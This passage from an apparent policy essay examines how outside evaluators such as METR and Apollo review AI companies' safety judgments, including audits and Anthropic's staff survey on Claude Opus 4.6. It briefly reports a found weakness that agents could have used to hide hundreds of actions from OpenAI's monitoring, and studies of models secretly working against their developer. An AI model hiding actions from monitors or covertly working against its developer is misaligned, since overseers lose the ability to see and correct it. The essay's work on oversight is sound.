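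Good reviews also take time. METR's investigation of Anthropic's research lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The employee has three weeks until the release. An outsider who started only when her final draft was ready could check the arithmetic but would have no time to repeat the practical trial.

### Evaluators inside the companies

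Evaluators who work inside a company can build on what they learned in earlier evaluations. They could also see rounds of testing that a team set aside, early drafts of the summary, and models the company never released. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outsiders access similar to an employee's.

In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for that work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice for testing whether Anthropic's judgments are biased.

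The arrangement with METR is stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only one in the top tier. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell the public that Anthropic asked and whether METR agreed.

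Six people may still be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the evaluators to the examiners regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams whose staff rotate. Rotation would also help with the familiarity threat, because evaluators who share an office with the assessors for years may come to like them and think as they do.

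OpenAI had tried a smaller version before it made its promise. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary in which the researchers could not say what OpenAI had removed. According to METR's list of its work, a METR employee had also found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March. So outsiders with access catch things that insiders miss. But they can demonstrate a security flaw, which makes an argument about one easier to settle than an argument about how much weight a small trial deserves.

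On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI gives each group the internal material it needs for its evaluation, and the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo's six people have four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice. That work is important, but it would not reveal whether OpenAI's own assessors lean towards release.

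Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but Apollo would struggle to publish an offhand remark like "we can't let them get there first", which might be the only trace of the hidden route from mission to safety judgment.

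### Audits and risk officers

Companies can also create independent posts of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored how well companies had done this by December 2025, as part of an assessment of 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

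The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audit, a team inside the company that checks whether others follow its procedures. The scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite.

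Anthropic's high score for its risk officer shows that the post exists on paper, but not that the officer, a co-founder of the company, is unswayed by its mission. An internal audit team could do useful work even if its members believed in the mission, because many of the procedures above produce dated records that they could check. Without knowing any biology, the auditors could confirm that the assessors fixed their standard before the results arrived and signed the finding before executives discussed rivals. They should report to the board, because auditors who report to the chief executive may hesitate to say that he broke the rules.

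Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. The lowest is the best that AI companies get today. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at the top could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Even a top-level audit could miss an assessor's sincere mistake in discounting a worrying result if it only checked whether the company's statements were honest. To catch such mistakes, auditors would have to weigh the evidence again themselves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and examine how companies make safety decisions, which would help.

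### Whether outsiders are independent enough

Outside reviewers could have the same bias as the company. METR promoted the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and many people who test AI for dangers entered the field with the same fears as Anthropic's founders. They may also have a reason to want Anthropic in the lead, because if a company that gives evaluators access fell behind one that doesn't, they would know less about the most dangerous models.

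They also depend on the companies for access. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. In August it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to its list of updates, so it does not need the companies' fees to survive. But it could not do much of its work without access, and a company that disliked a harsh review could offer less access next time.

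METR's conduct gives some reassurance. In its original review of the February report, it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on that report's evidence alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. In November METR concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they had not crossed. Both times, however, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. A sceptic could say that reviewers who depend on the company for access would criticise the reasoning and accept the conclusion, but an honest reviewer would do the same if the risk really was low.

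Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they review. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and auditors could be paid from other sources. A non-profit with government-approved standards could supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit American companies. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, so they could also benefit from it.

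These measures would not change what reviewers believe, so a company could also give the same evidence to a second panel with no position on the race, such as microbiologists who have never worked on AI. The panel would estimate only how dangerous the model is, so it would not need to hear about competitors. It would need someone to explain the tests, and that person could influence its estimate. If the panel's estimate matched those of METR and the company, a shared belief about the race would be unlikely to explain the agreement.

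### The procedures applied to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's finding in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher shows how much the procedures might change in practice. In the staff survey behind the finding, according to METR, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could do the job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

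Five of the 16 employees surveyed did not choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five but did not follow up in the same way with the others. It reported that the five had been thinking of an easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. One never directly answered the question, and the other four moved to "unlikely". METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. But checking only the worrying answers can correct mistakes in only one direction, because it misses any employee who misread the question and wrongly chose "unlikely". Respondents could also see from the survey's title that it concerned a safety threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

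| Procedure | Probable effect on the February finding |
|---|---|
| Recusal of public advocates | Little, because the finding rested on a survey of staff |
| Signing the finding before discussing rivals | None that the public record reveals |
| Fixing the standard in advance | Could have reversed it, depending on the rule |
| Neutral wording and a "below 1%" option | Unknown, but the answers would have meant much more |
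| Asking again without the rival | Probably none, because the published argument was about the model |
| Minority opinions | Readers would have had the five employees' own reasons |
| Outside review before the release | Anthropic would probably have needed more evidence |

Reversing Anthropic's result would have required a rule such as "count first answers, and if more than two people think the model could do the job, we cannot rule it out". Five people would have exceeded that limit. A rule to question all 16 again and count their second answers might have produced the same result as Anthropic's. Fixing the rule in advance would have helped because nobody would have known which version favoured the release.

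METR began its official review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, too late to affect a decision made in February. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR, including months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research, did not exist before the release. That evidence suggests that the 15 people who ended up answering "unlikely" were right, so scoring their answers as forecasts would have counted in their favour.

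A fixed standard could have changed the finding, but Opus 4.6 would probably still have gone on sale, because Anthropic voluntarily published much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.
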